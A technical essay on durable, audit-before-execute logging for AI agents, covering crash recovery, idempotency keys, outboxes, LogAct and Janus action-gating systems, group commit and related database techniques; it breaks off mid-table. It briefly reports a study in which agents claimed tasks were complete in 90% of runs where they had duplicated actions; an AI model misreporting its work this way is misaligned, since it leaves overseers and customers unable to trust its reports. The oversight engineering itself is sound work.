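On a computer with one 7,200 rpm hard disk, external synchrony ran a test that created, changed and deleted thousands of small files within 7% of the speed of a file system that didn't wait for the disk. It was more than a hundred times faster than a file system that safely flushed every change. This was the best case for the method, because the test produced no output to hold back. In a software build that printed a lot to the screen, external synchrony stayed within 3% of the system that didn't wait, though computation took up most of the time in that test.

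An agent could benefit in the same way. It could read local files, run calculations and draft an email while its earlier records were still being written to disk, and would have to wait only before sending the email. The time saved depends on how much work the agent does between outside actions. If every step is a call to another company's service, almost no work can overlap with the disk writes. A request to a remotely hosted model would also count as output under the strict definition, though a designer might reasonably exempt it from an audit rule.

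Nightingale and colleagues also point out a drawback. The program continues before anyone knows whether the disk write succeeded. An agent working this way could take several steps that depend on a record that then fails to reach the disk. None of those steps would have had any effect outside the machine, but somebody would have to discard them.

### Four places where one action can crash

Suppose an agent's refund has an intent record and an outcome record, both flushed to disk. The system can crash at four points.

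| When the crash comes | What the log holds | What has happened | What recovery can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is durable | Nothing | No refund | Request a new decision and start again |
| After the intent record, before the refund | Intent only | No refund | Check with the provider, then send the refund or cancel it |
| After the refund, before the outcome record is durable | Intent only | Refund made | Check with the provider, then write the missing outcome record |
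| After the outcome record | Intent and outcome | Refund made | Continue with the next step |

The log is identical in the second and third rows, but the customer has the money in only one of them. A database would distinguish the two cases by reading the page. Here, recovery has to query the payment provider, and the answer may be out of date.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker (a program that carries out operations for coding agents) with a similar pair of records. If the broker can't append the first record, it doesn't run the operation. If it can't append the final one, it reports an audit failure, but the operation has already taken effect. The broker was measured with flushing of individual audit records turned off, and in that configuration a power cut could erase even the first record.

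Recovery requires the intent record to contain the exact request and its destination as well as the decision. The outcome record must contain whatever the provider returned, such as a payment reference. Audit-before-execute doesn't require the outcome record to be durable before the agent continues. If both kinds of record go into the same sequential log, flushing the agent's next intent record also stores the previous outcome. The agent's last outcome has no later intent record to trigger a flush, so the system should flush it after a short delay.

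### Why checking first isn't enough

If the first request may still be on its way, a system that finds a lone intent record can't guarantee exactly one refund by looking for the refund and resending it only if it's missing. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*

Suppose the request times out. It may have been lost, or it may be sitting in a queue and about to run δ seconds later. The provider's list of payments may also lag behind by λ seconds. Until the delayed refund shows up in the list, every check gives the same answer in both cases, namely that there is no refund. An agent that always completes its task must eventually send the request again, say within *T* seconds. If

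$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then it sends the second request before it could have learned about the first, and the customer gets two refunds.

Waiting helps if the provider guarantees that no request stays in flight longer than some limit Δ. The agent can then wait for Δ + λ seconds, check once and act on the answer. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Li also measured how often agents duplicate actions, using simulated services and nine recent models over 25,930 runs. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models, told to act exactly once, created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. That rate was 56% when the request was still in flight and 74% when the network delivered the request twice. The models were good at checking, but in the last two cases a check couldn't have revealed the problem in time.

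### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique identifier that the sender attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. The receiver carries out the request at most once per key and returns the original result if the key arrives again. For an agent's refund, the key serves the same purpose as the LSN on a database page, which is to show whether a change has already been made.

Li proves that resending with the same key until a confirmation arrives gives exactly one effect, even if the original request arrives late. The proof assumes the receiver honours the key and resumes a partly finished batch where it stopped. In the simulation, offering keys on every write cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. When software outside the model attached the keys, 99% of runs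 completed the task with no duplicates.

The enforcement point should therefore create the key and store it in the intent record before sending anything. If it kept the key only in memory, a crash would erase it, and the retry would look like a new refund. The outcome record shouldn't rely on the agent's report, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

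Oathpost's client library reuses a key when it retries a request for a decision, which prevents a duplicate record in the log. That key doesn't protect against a duplicate refund, which requires a key that the payment provider recognises. Many services don't accept keys at all, including the mail service in Li's simulation. There, sent emails can't be recalled, and new messages take two minutes to appear in a search of the Sent folder.

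### Outboxes and compensating actions

An outbox is a durable list of effects waiting to be sent. The system writes the refund to the outbox together with its audit record, and a separate relay process sends it afterwards. The relay can send only what is on the list, so the record always comes first. But if the relay crashes after sending the refund and before marking it as sent, it sends the refund again when it restarts. An outbox therefore usually delivers each effect at least once, and the receiver still needs a key to recognise the repeat.

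Arslan compared fourteen other agent systems based on what their papers state. Four make an effect wait until it has been recorded, and three state that they do not. In one of those three, recording "must never stall or fail the agent", which is a reasonable aim for a monitoring tool but incompatible with writing the audit record before the agent acts.

A compensating action makes up for an earlier action without erasing it, as when a company charges a customer by mistake and then pays the money back. Workflow systems often organise long tasks as sagas, in which each step has a compensating action. If a saga fails partway through, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Arslan tested this by making a notice fail after a loan payment in five sagas. All five took the payment back and ended in the compensated state.

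Compensating for an action does not fully undo it. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice for a time. For an email that disclosed something private, the closest thing to compensation is a second email asking the recipient to delete it. A compensating action is also an outside action, with its own intent record and the same four crash points. It is safe only once somebody knows that the original action happened, because reversing a payment that never went out creates a new error.

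Suppose recovery finds an intent record with no recorded outcome, and the receiver ignores idempotency keys and can't reliably report whether it already performed the action. Recovery can send the request again and risk performing the action twice, or hold back and risk never performing it. The better choice depends on the action. Repeating a status notification is harmless, but a payment that may already have gone through should probably go to a person for review.

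### LogAct: intentions and votes in a shared log

Balakrishnan and colleagues, who work at Meta, built LogAct around a log that every part of the agent reads and writes. Each agent has its own log, and an action passes through it as follows:

1. The driver calls the language model and appends the model's answer, along with the intended action.
2. One or more voters read the intention, check it and append their votes. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.
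3. The decider reads the votes and appends either a commit or an abort.
4. The executor reads the commit, runs the action and appends the result.

With one voter, four entries are on the log before the action runs. The log restricts which entries each component may write, so a voter can be limited to appending votes. Only the executor runs code written by the model, and in the full design it is isolated from the voters and the decider. The separation is weaker when LogAct is added to existing agent software. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, LogAct uses hooks that write to the log and wait for a vote before each action, but the driver and the executor are not separated from each other.

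After a crash, most components recover by rereading the log. The driver doesn't have to repeat its model calls, because the log already contains the answers. The executor can't simply repeat its last action, so LogAct aims to execute each action at most once. A restarted executor appends a special entry, which the driver passes to the language model. The model then proposes ways to inspect and repair the environment, and each proposal goes to the voters like any other action.

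Balakrishnan and colleagues tried this on an agent computing checksums, short fingerprints of data, for 2,000 folders. They stopped it after 1,184 because it was running slowly. A recovery agent read the log and the partial output, found the inefficient code, replaced it and finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. This was a favourable case because the results so far were in a file and computing a checksum twice does no harm. With a refund, the recovery agent would check whether the money had been sent before retrying, and Li's proof applies to that method too.

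The measured overhead of logging was small. An agent that wrote, compiled and ran a short C program took about 30 seconds and produced roughly 80 KB of log, of which 70 KB was its initial instructions. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, even when the log was stored in a geographically distributed database. But the test used one agent with its own log, so it doesn't show what happens when many agents share a log.

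The checks may take longer than writing the log. In a separate test with an older model, adding a rule-based voter raised the average time per task from 6.7 to 10.6 seconds, and adding a second, model-based voter raised it to 12.2 seconds. Some of that increase may come from agents trying something else after a refusal.

### Janus: a proxy that holds the effect, or a library that asks

Janus, Arslan's system, handles an action in one of two ways. The stronger one uses a proxy in front of a tool server that speaks the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools:

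1. The agent's call reaches the proxy, which turns it into a step of a saga and records the proposed facts, such as the amount.
2. Janus decides from the recorded facts whether the step may proceed. If it needs an answer from a person or a checking program, it records that answer too.
3. The effect waits in an outbox until the saga has committed.
4. The outbox durably records that it is about to release the effect, and then sends the call to the tool server.

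Delivery is at least once. The outbox stores an idempotency key for each effect, but the proxy doesn't forward it, so a tool server that crashes during a release may receive the same call twice. Forwarding the key would fix this for servers that use it to detect duplicates.

The other way is a client library inside the agent's program, which waits for the proposal and the verdict to become durable and then runs the action itself. This relies on the program to respect a refusal, and it can also let an action take effect before it has been checked. Janus can check a step before it runs, or after it runs but before its effect goes out. The later check works with the proxy because the effect is still in the outbox. With the library, the effect happens as the step runs, so a payment with only later checks goes out before Janus has made them. The library's version accepts such a plan, although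 the proxy's version refuses it.

In Arslan's example, a lending application, the proxy needed 34 changed lines of code and the library 45, so the proxy's stronger protection wasn't harder to add. However, all of Arslan's experiments with a real language model used the library. At light load, a checked step took a median of 5.39 ms, including writing the durable record.

Arslan tested recovery by killing Janus's coordinating process at every transition in a set of scenarios, 144 times in one setup and 81 in another. Each time, the resumed work reached the same result as an uninterrupted run. Arslan also killed and restarted the log writer 81,033 times and found no damage to the log. These are strong results for process crashes, but Arslan didn't test power loss or report how often a tool server received a call twice.

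LogAct and Janus's proxy therefore handle a lone intent record in opposite ways. LogAct's executor doesn't repeat the action on its own, so the action may be left undone until the model has investigated. Janus's outbox sends the action again, so Janus is much safer with a receiver that ignores repeats.

### Temporal and Restate

Durable-execution engines such as Temporal and Restate were solving a similar problem before agents became common. They run workflows, which are programs that must survive crashes. According to Arslan, before an outside call happens, such an engine records the decision to make it in the workflow's history. After a crash, the engine runs the workflow's code again and supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the calls. Writing the record before the call is close to the ordering in audit-before-execute.

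Arslan notes, though, that the history belongs to the engine and isn't built to reveal tampering or to let an outsider check it. To use it as an audit log, a developer would have to add the policy decision to each entry and protect the entries against later changes.

Balakrishnan and colleagues object that these engines require developers to specify the steps and their compensating actions in advance, whereas an agent chooses each step as it goes. The objection about steps seems too strong. A loop that calls a model to choose the next action and then carries it out is a fixed program, and an engine could record the model's choice like any other unpredictable result. LogAct's driver recovers in essentially this way. Compensation is harder because developers can't write an undo in advance for code the model hasn't written yet.

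Balakrishnan and colleagues describe durable-execution engines as aiming for exactly-once execution. An engine can achieve this within its own history, but if it crashes after issuing a refund and before recording the result, it faces the same choice as any other system that has only an intent record. Arslan didn't run such an engine under the same faults as Janus, so it isn't known which would recover better or add less overhead per action.

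## Group commit: one flush for many records

All of these systems make an outside action wait until its record is in storage. In Oathpost and in Beshane's prototype, each record in a chain also waits for its own flush, so Beshane's maximum throughput stayed near 243 records a second regardless of the number of threads. Flushing ten short records usually takes about as long as flushing one, so group commit lets all the records waiting at a given moment share a single flush. Group commit keeps the audit-before-execute guarantee as long as no caller gets an answer before the flush covering its record has succeeded.

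### The algorithm

Suppose twenty agents ask to issue refunds within a few milliseconds of each other. A decision point with group commit would handle them like this:

1. Each request goes through the policy check. Its record then joins a queue, and the caller waits.
2. The first caller to find no flush in progress becomes the leader. (Some systems use a dedicated writer thread instead.)
3. The leader takes every record in the queue, gives each one its number and hash, and appends them all to the log.
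4. The leader requests one flush and waits for it to finish.
5. If the flush succeeds, every caller in the batch receives its decision. If it fails, every caller gets an error.
6. Requests that arrived in the meantime have formed a new queue, and the first of them becomes the next leader.

Batch size adjusts to the load, so nobody has to choose it. Most batches hold one record when requests are rare, and they grow as the load rises because more records gather during each flush.

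The condition that preserves the rule is short. If a request's record has number *i*, then

$$\text{answer request } i \text{ only if } i \le D$$

where *D* is the last record in the durable prefix, the unbroken run of records that are all known to be durable. A successful flush moves *D* up to the last record that the leader had appended before the flush began. Records appended later have to wait for the next flush, even if some of them happened to reach the disk.

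A crash in step 4 may leave all, some or none of the batch on disk. No caller has an answer yet, so no refund has gone out, and an auditor can still infer that an action without a record didn't run. But a crash just after the flush can leave records of twenty approved refunds that never happened, which someone then has to sort out. If the flush fails, all twenty agents are refused at once.

### Waiting for company

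If every commit needs its own flush and the disk can do *K* flushes a second, the database can't exceed *K* transactions a second. *Implementing Commit*, a set of University of Washington course notes, describes this limit, which led databases to group commit. Database researchers trace the technique to *Implementation Techniques for Main Memory Database Systems* (DeWitt, Katz and colleagues, 1984). When a database keeps all its data in memory, the log is the main reason it still has to wait for a disk.

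The course notes describe a version that delays the flush if the last page of the log isn't full, so that more records can join. PostgreSQL has a timer for this, called commit_delay. PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration* explains that the leader sleeps for a set number of microseconds before it flushes, while other transactions queue behind it. It skips the sleep if too few other transactions are active. The Build's *All Your GUCs in a Row* gives the default threshold as five and points out that the delay only adds latency if no other transactions are there to join.

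In older versions of PostgreSQL, each transaction in the group slept separately for the full delay. Haas's *Make commit_delay much smarter* describes the change that made only the first transaction sleep and let the others wait until its flush finished.

PostgreSQL's documentation suggests starting with a delay of half the time a flush takes. CYBERTEC's *commit_delay for better performance* (2025) tested a range of delays on a laptop whose disk was throttled to 1,000 operations a second, similar to the limits cloud providers impose. A flush took about 2 ms.

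| Delay | Transactions per second | Disk operations per second | Transactions per operation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,576 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 ms | 2,183 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 1 ms | 2,738 | 600 | 4.6 |
| 2 ms | 2,051 | 430 | 4.8 |

The best delay was 1 ms, half the flush time, and it raised throughput by 74% (calculated). Doubling the delay barely increased group size, so the extra waiting was wasted. None of these settings put a committed transaction at risk, because each commit still waited for its flush.

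The first row also shows some grouping without any delay, because transactions that become ready during one flush share the next. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, this effect is large enough with many clients that adding a timer helps less.

MariaDB, another database, can end the wait when enough commits have gathered or when the oldest has waited long enough. It also ends the wait early if another transaction needs a lock that one of the waiting commits holds. MariaDB's *Group Commit for the Binary Log* recommends checking whether grouping is working by dividing the number of commits by the number of groups over the same period. In its example, 100 commits in 25 groups gives four per flush. An audit log could report the same ratio, and a value close to 1 under heavy load would suggest that something is preventing records from sharing a flush.

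### How much throughput it adds

A simple model of group commit is

$$\text{throughput} = \min\left(\frac{B}{t_{\text{flush}}},\; r_{\text{append}}\right)$$

where *B* is the number of records in a batch, $t_{\text{flush}}$ is the time one flush takes and $r_{\text{append}}$ is the rate at which the system can prepare and append records without flushing them. The first term grows with the batch. The second doesn't, so beyond some size a bigger batch gains nothing.

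Beshane's prototype has no group commit, but its measurements can be used to estimate the throughput group commit would give. One flush takes about 4.1 ms, and buffered records are appended at 27,193 to 30,884 a second. With 64 callers waiting at the start of each flush, the model gives 64 / 0.0041 s, or about 15,600 records a second (calculated), which is 64 times the measured 243. The append rate would become the limit with between 110 and 130 callers waiting (calculated).

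The figure of 15,600 records a second is optimistic because it assumes that the leader can append the next batch while the previous flush is still running. At Beshane's buffered rates, appending 64 records takes a little over 2 ms. If the leader has to wait for the previous flush to end before appending, each round takes more than 6 ms and throughput drops to about 10,000 records a second (calculated).

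It also assumes that 64 callers are waiting every time a flush starts, which requires more than 64 agents. If there are exactly 64, and each sends a new request as soon as it gets an answer, the first to return starts a flush almost alone and the others miss it. The agents then settle into two groups that take turns, with 32 in each flush on average, for about 7,800 records a second (calculated). A timer helps in this case. If the leader waited half a flush time for the others to return, each round would take about 6.2 ms but carry all 64 records, raising throughput to about 10,400 a second (calculated, with appending still overlapping the flush).

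Group commit adds at most one flush time to a caller's wait. A request that arrives during a flush waits for that flush to end and then for its own, so it takes between 4.1 and 8.2 ms, or about 6.2 ms on average if requests arrive at random (calculated). A timer adds its own delay. Under heavy load, group commit shortens the wait as well as raising throughput. Without it, the last of 64 callers queueing for one flush each would wait about 262 ms (calculated from Beshane's 4.1 ms).

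#### A lone agent

An agent that waits for each answer before making its next request never has more than one record in the queue, so *B* is 1, every record needs its own flush, and the ceiling stays at 243 a second. A timer would only make that agent slower. Group commit could help a single agent that sends several independent tool calls at once, since their records can share a flush.

MariaDB gives three parallel transactions as the minimum for grouping to be useful. While the first one flushes, the other two queue up and share the next flush, which saves one flush in three. MariaDB also says that grouping does little if transactions rarely have to wait for one another's flushes. Agents that act only every few seconds would rarely cause such waits unless there were many of them. If each agent made one tool call every five seconds, Beshane's prototype could flush every record separately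 for about 1,200 agents (calculated), though long queues would form with fewer agents than that.

#### When flushes are fast

Group commit may gain little on a fast drive. *Moving on From Group Commit* (Nguyen, Alhomssi and colleagues, 2025) reports that writes of up to 64 KB to a data-centre drive with power-loss protection took about 0.011 ms each. At that speed a log could make about 90,000 separate writes a second (calculated), roughly three times the append rate of Beshane's prototype. The append rate would therefore be the limit even with one record per batch.

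Large batches can also delay transactions. Nguyen and colleagues timed a fast research database, LeanStore, in which a single thread collected and flushed the logs of all the other threads. A transaction took 1.8 seconds on average, including 0.012 ms to run and 142 ms to flush. The rest was spent queueing and checking which transactions were safe to acknowledge. The thread completed only 24 rounds in ten seconds and wrote about 300 MB in each.

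Audit log batches are unlikely to be nearly that large, since 64 one-kilobyte records total only 64 KB. But the measurement shows the risk of having one thread do all the work for a batch. Even when the flush is short, callers wait until that thread gets to them.

### A lock can prevent sharing

Group commit works only if several records can wait for the same flush. If a writer holds the log's lock until its flush finishes, the next record can't be appended until the first is durable. Every batch then contains only one record, however long the timer is set to wait.

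MySQL had this problem for years. Its storage engine, InnoDB, kept one log, and MySQL kept a second, the binary log, which copies of the database use to stay up to date. Both logs had to list transactions in the same order. According to MySQL's *Group Commit of Binary Log*, InnoDB enforced that order with a lock that let only one transaction at a time write to the binary log, so no two transactions could share a flush of that log.

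Nielsen's *Fixing MySQL group commit (part 1)* compared throughput with the binary log on and off as the number of threads rose. Throughput rose steeply with the log off but stayed flat with it on. At 64 threads on hard disks, the binary log made the database about a hundred times slower. Part of the slowdown came from needing three flushes per commit instead of one, but most came from commits no longer sharing flushes.

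The solution was to separate ordering from flushing. In *Efficient group commit for binary log*, a design note for MariaDB, InnoDB assigns a transaction its place in the log buffer during a short step, under a lock that only one transaction can hold at a time. InnoDB writes the buffer to disk and flushes it after the lock is released.

Oathpost has the same problem, because it keeps a tenant's chain locked until the commit returns. PostgreSQL can share a flush between records of different tenants, but never between two records of the same tenant. Shaw proposes a fix much like MariaDB's but has not measured it. Oathpost would hold the lock only while it gave the record its place and hash. It would then release the lock, and the caller would wait until a shared flush made its record durable. Record 501 could then join the chain before record 500 was durable, but its caller would have to wait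 until both were durable.

In Oathpost, though, this repair would gain little by itself. Removing the wait for the flush entirely raised maximum throughput only from 77 to 96 records a second, and sharing flushes can't raise it further.

To gain more, Oathpost would also have to reduce the other work it does under the lock. Of the 13.0 ms per record, about 2.5 ms is the flush, 4.5 ms is round trips to the database and 6.0 ms is other work, probably mostly preparing the record. A batch can share its round trips, because one database call can insert ten records. The other work has to be done for each record, but most of it could happen before the decision point takes the lock. Only the final hash would have to stay under the lock, because it depends on the previous record, and hashing added only about 0.04 ms per record in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

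The table gives the ceiling for one chain with batches of ten records. The figures after the first row are calculated from Shaw's estimates, and the last figure excludes the short time the final hash takes.

| Change | Time under the lock per record | Records per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 ms | 77 |
| Share the flush | 10.75 ms | 93 |
| Share the flush and the round trips | 6.7 ms | 149 |
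| Also prepare records before taking the lock | 0.7 ms | about 1,400 |

The last figure is only the limit set by the lock. A processor still has to do the preparation, and sixteen separate chains on the same laptop together reached only 215 records a second. Each decision also involves 15.7 ms of work outside the append. A batched version of Oathpost would probably hit some other limit well before 1,400. Judging by the table, the preparation work matters most and is the place to start, followed by the round trips and then the flush.

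### Janus: a fast log behind slower decisions

Janus already uses group commit. A single writer appends all records, and callers that arrive together share one flush. Arslan measured the log by itself in a run of 150,000 events, with different numbers of producers writing at once.

| Producers | Events per second | p99 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83,765 | 0.97 ms |
| 256 | 195,393 | 3.06 ms |
| 1,024 | 315,106 | over 10 ms |

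As the model predicts, more producers means bigger batches and more throughput, but also longer waits. Going from 64 to 256 producers, a fourfold increase, raised throughput only 2.3 times (calculated), so something other than the flush was already beginning to limit throughput.

The absolute numbers are less trustworthy. Janus requested a flush for each commit, but it ran in Docker Desktop on a laptop, where the virtual disk may have confirmed flushes that never happened. Arslan says that the results don't verify durability, and the timings also give some reason for doubt. If each producer waited for its event before sending the next, an event took 0.76 ms on average with 64 producers (calculated). Beshane's computer, made by Apple like Arslan's, needed 4.1 ms for a flush. With flushes that slow, 64 producers could write at most 15,600 events a second, less than a fifth of what Arslan measured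 with that many producers. Arslan's disk might be faster, but this evidence is too weak to plan a system around 195,393 durable events a second.

Writing the log is only part of an agent's wait. Arslan also measured the total delay that Janus adds to a step that needs permission, from the proposal through the decision and the durable record to the commit. The target was a median of 25 ms or less.

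| Steps in progress at once | Median added delay |
|---|---|
| 1 (empty log) | 5.39 ms |
| 8 (2,000 earlier sagas in the log) | 13.46 ms |
| 64 | 22.70–26.77 ms over fourteen runs |
| 256 | 65.90 ms |

Seven of the fourteen runs with 64 steps missed the target. A run with 1,024 simultaneous steps used up the virtual machine's 16 GB of memory.

Janus answers queries from database tables called projections, which it builds by reading the log. At high load, most of the delay came from decisions waiting for the relevant projection to catch up with the latest records. Appending to the log wasn't the cause, and neither was checking the rules, which took only 0.01 to 0.02 ms for a decision involving four checks. Arslan found that splitting the log into parts would recover only a small fraction of the time.

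If 256 steps run at once, each takes 65.90 ms, and a new one starts whenever one finishes, Janus completes about 3,900 steps a second (calculated). Each step writes several events, but the total is still far below the 195,393 events a second that the log accepted by itself. Speeding up the flush further would hardly help Janus. The same applies to any system whose decisions depend on earlier records, such as how much an agent has already spent today. Such a system has to read its log as quickly as it writes it.

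#### Janus's time against the model's

The lending experiment gives an idea of how much this matters to one agent. Janus and its log ran directly on the laptop, with the strongest flush that Apple's system offers. Across three versions of the experiment, Janus's median time per loan application was 81 to 126 ms, or 6% to 10% of the language model's median of 1,236 to 1,351 ms. That is much more than the 0.2% that Xi reported for a different set of controls, though the delay would still be hard for a user to notice.

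Many applications stopped before the payment, which lowers those medians. For applications that completed all four steps, Janus added 136 ms in two versions of the experiment and 162 ms in the third. The first figure is 34 ms a step (calculated), over six times the 5.39 ms measured in Docker Desktop. Real flushes may explain part of the difference, but the agent also had to reach Janus from a container over a virtual network, which takes time. Applications went through one at a time, so the experiment did not measure how group commit performs with a real model and many agents. Arslan also left out the time an agent spent waiting for a separate checking program to answer, because the agent checked for the answer only every 50 ms.

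### One signature for a batch

Records in a batch can also share a digital signature, which lets an auditor check who wrote a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Signing each record separately takes processor time and space, but with a Merkle tree, one signature can cover thousands of records.

To build the tree, the log hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root, so signing the root protects them all. To prove that a record belongs to the batch, the log supplies the other hash from each pair on the path from that record to the root. An auditor combines these with the record's own hash to recompute the root, then checks the root's signature. A batch of *n* records needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes per proof, which is 6 for 64 records and 17 for 100,000 (calculated).

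In Beshane's measurements, building and signing a tree took 97 ms for 100,000 records, or about 0.001 ms per record (calculated), and 0.116 ms for 100 records. Checking one record's proof took 0.004 ms, and checking the signature took 0.026 ms. Building and signing a tree for every batch would add little time to a 4.1 ms flush.

Beshane's signed batches, called epochs, don't delay the agent. The prototype flushes each record, returns an individually signed receipt, and later builds the epoch from records already in the log. Janus similarly groups its records into segments and signs each segment once. A test log of 100 million events had 2,940 segments, so each signature covered about 34,000 events on average (calculated).

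Signing later is compatible with audit-before-execute, which requires a durable record but not a signed one. But until a signature covers the newest records, someone with access to the log could rewrite them and recompute the hash chain. Beshane also warns that the operator could leave out a record before sealing an epoch. The client's signed receipt is then the only evidence of the missing record.

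A log could close this gap by signing the root of each group-commit batch before answering. Every caller would receive the same signature with a different short proof. The log would need one signature per flush instead of one per record, and no action would run before its record was signed.

### Certificate Transparency: a promise or a wait

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, has tried both ways of answering callers whose records go into a batch. Websites prove their identity with these certificates, which are issued by organisations called certificate authorities. The logs exist so that anyone can spot a certificate that an authority issued wrongly. Each log is a Merkle tree with a signed root.

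When an authority submits a certificate, a traditional log can reply at once with a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate within the maximum merge delay, conventionally 24 hours. Educated Guesswork explains that logs were designed this way because waiting for proof that the certificate was in the log would have delayed issuing it.

Some logs did not add certificates as promised. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) reports several incidents and near misses in which a log stopped working while it still had certificates to add. Let's Encrypt is a large certificate authority that also runs logs, so it has experience with the problem as both a user and an operator of logs.

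If a promise is broken, the authority still has the signed statement as evidence, so an auditor can find the failure afterwards. This helps with certificates, which stay in use for weeks or months and which an authority can revoke. It is much less useful for a refund, because a signed promise could prove that the audit log failed, but the money would already have moved without a stored record.

Sunlight, a newer kind of log, makes the caller wait instead, using a form of group commit with a long timer. According to *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024), it collects submissions and adds them to the tree once a second. The release condition is the same, so Sunlight returns no timestamp until the certificate is in the tree. A submission takes about 700 ms on average and 1.5 seconds at most.

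The timestamp also includes the certificate's position in the log, so the log can't return a timestamp until it has assigned that position. This guards against a later change that speeds things up by answering earlier. An agent's decision point could similarly return the record's number with each ALLOW. It would still have to wait for the flush before sending the ALLOW, because the number would show only that the record had a place in the chain.

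Sunlight handles a large volume even though it waits for batches. Let's Encrypt was issuing over four million certificates a day in 2024, or about 46 a second (calculated). *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt put all of its certificates, which make up most of the publicly trusted certificates on the web, into its Sunlight logs, and that a single server comfortably handled the writing for each log. Valsorda designed the system for 30 times the web's issuance rate at the time. The major browsers' policies now allow logs with Sunlight's interface.

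Certificate authorities can easily wait a second, since each certificate is issued once and used for a long time. An agent may make dozens of tool calls in a row. At 700 ms each, fifty calls would add 35 seconds to a task (calculated), so an audit log for agents needs a much shorter batching interval. On Beshane's disk, a new batch could finish every 4.1 ms.

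## Pipelining and parallel logs

Group commit lets many records share a flush, but each caller still waits for it, and usually so does the thread serving that caller. Pipelining starts later work during this wait. The decision point can check the next request and prepare its record, and the agent can plan its next step. A refund still has to wait until its record is flushed, because nobody can reverse it if the record is lost.

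### Releasing locks before the flush

A database transaction locks the data it changes so that no other transaction can change it at the same time. Traditionally, it keeps those locks until its log records are on disk. *Aether* (Johnson, Pandis and colleagues, 2010) describes a banking test with 60 clients on a server that could run 64 threads at once. The server was idle 75% of the time because transactions were waiting for locks that others held while their log records were being flushed to disk.

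With early lock release, a transaction gives up its locks as soon as its commit record is in the log's memory buffer. Suppose one transaction takes 450 dollars from an account and another then reads the new balance. The second can finish its work before the first is on disk, under two conditions:

1. The second transaction's commit record must reach the disk after the first one's.
2. If the first transaction fails, the second must fail too.

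A log written strictly in order meets the first condition automatically. The database returns a result to the client only after the transaction and everything it depends on are durable.

Early lock release made the banking test up to 35 times faster with a slow disk that took 10 ms per write, and about twice as fast with flash storage that took 0.1 ms. The gain also depended on how often transactions needed the same data. If they rarely did, there was little waiting to remove, and if they nearly always did, they queued for locks even when the flush took no time.

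Oathpost's chain head is close to that last case, since every append for a tenant needs the same row. Releasing the lock before the flush would therefore help Oathpost only a little, and far less than it would help Beshane's prototype.

The second condition matters for hash chains. If record 500 never reaches the disk, the decision point must also refuse the request logged in record 501, because that record's hash covers the hash of record 500. Beshane's prototype takes the simplest approach and stops accepting requests after any failed append or flush.

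### Letting the thread do something else

Early lock release helps other transactions, but the thread that ran the first one still sleeps through the flush. Putting a thread to sleep and waking it takes several microseconds of processor time, which adds up at tens of thousands of transactions a second. Johnson and colleagues avoid this with flush pipelining:

1. The thread places its finished transaction in a queue and starts on another.
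2. A separate thread flushes the log after a set number of transactions, number of bytes or length of time.
3. When the flush succeeds, that thread reports which transactions are now durable.
4. A worker thread returns to each of those transactions and answers its client.

In the banking test, this raised throughput by up to 22%. In a test of short updates to a phone company's database, flush pipelining and early lock release together raised throughput by 68%. The combination matched the throughput of asynchronous commit without the risk of losing acknowledged work. Individual clients waited longer than with asynchronous commit because their replies still came after the flush.

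Oathpost would gain little from this step. Its decision point has 32 threads for handling requests. If each thread waited 10 ms per request for a copy in a distant region, the waits alone would limit throughput to 3,200 requests a second (calculated). Oathpost's lock sets a much lower limit.

### Many writers at once

On a fast drive, the next bottleneck is the log's memory buffer, where threads queue to add their records. *Scalable Database Logging for Multicores* (Jung, Han and Kang, 2017) describes ELEDA, which keeps a single log but lets many threads fill its buffer at the same time. Each thread reserves a stretch of the buffer with one indivisible processor instruction, then copies its record in. A long record may still be incomplete when a later, shorter one is finished, so the buffer can contain holes. A dedicated thread tracks where the first hole begins, and another flushes the buffer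 up to that point.

Jung and colleagues tested ELEDA in two storage engines, WiredTiger and Shore-MT, on a 36-core server with two data-centre drives. In WiredTiger, throughput with 32 threads rose 71-fold to 3.9 million transactions a second, while average commit latency rose from 0.576 ms to 1.3 ms. In Shore-MT, throughput rose about 6.3-fold and latency rose from 0.171 ms to 6.4 ms. The test transactions never touched the same data, which favours a high rate.

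At 3.9 million transactions a second and 1.3 ms each, about 5,000 transactions were waiting at any moment (calculated). The original WiredTiger had only 32 in progress, one per thread. ELEDA's throughput therefore depends on a very large number of callers that can wait. Producing that load would take nearly 20 million agents, each making one tool call every five seconds (calculated).

The other approach is to give each thread its own log. Nguyen and colleagues did this in LeanStore, the database whose single flushing thread had delayed transactions by 1.8 seconds on average. In their replacement, autonomous commit, each worker flushes its own log once it has collected a small amount, such as 4 KB, and any worker can check which transactions are safe to acknowledge. Workers can also flush each other's waiting records.

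With the 4 KB setting and 96 threads, 90% of transactions in a standard test committed within 0.175 ms. The best competing method took about 2.2 seconds, calculated from the reported ratio, and had lower throughput. A 16 KB setting reached 11 million transactions a second on 192 threads, so the lowest latency and the highest throughput came from different configurations.

These results depend on a drive that has power-loss protection and can handle many small writes at once. Nguyen and colleagues expect the method to do worse than group commit on mechanical disks, where a write takes milliseconds. The size threshold also needs an exception for quiet periods. With 1 KB audit records, a lone agent would otherwise wait for three more records to reach the 4 KB threshold, so a worker flushes what it has when it is likely to become idle.

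### Why record 5 waits for record 4

Writes that are in progress at the same time can finish out of order. Suppose five agents ask for refunds and their records enter one hash chain as records 1 to 5. The storage system confirms records 1, 2, 3 and 5, but record 4 is delayed.

| Record | Durable? | May its refund go out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
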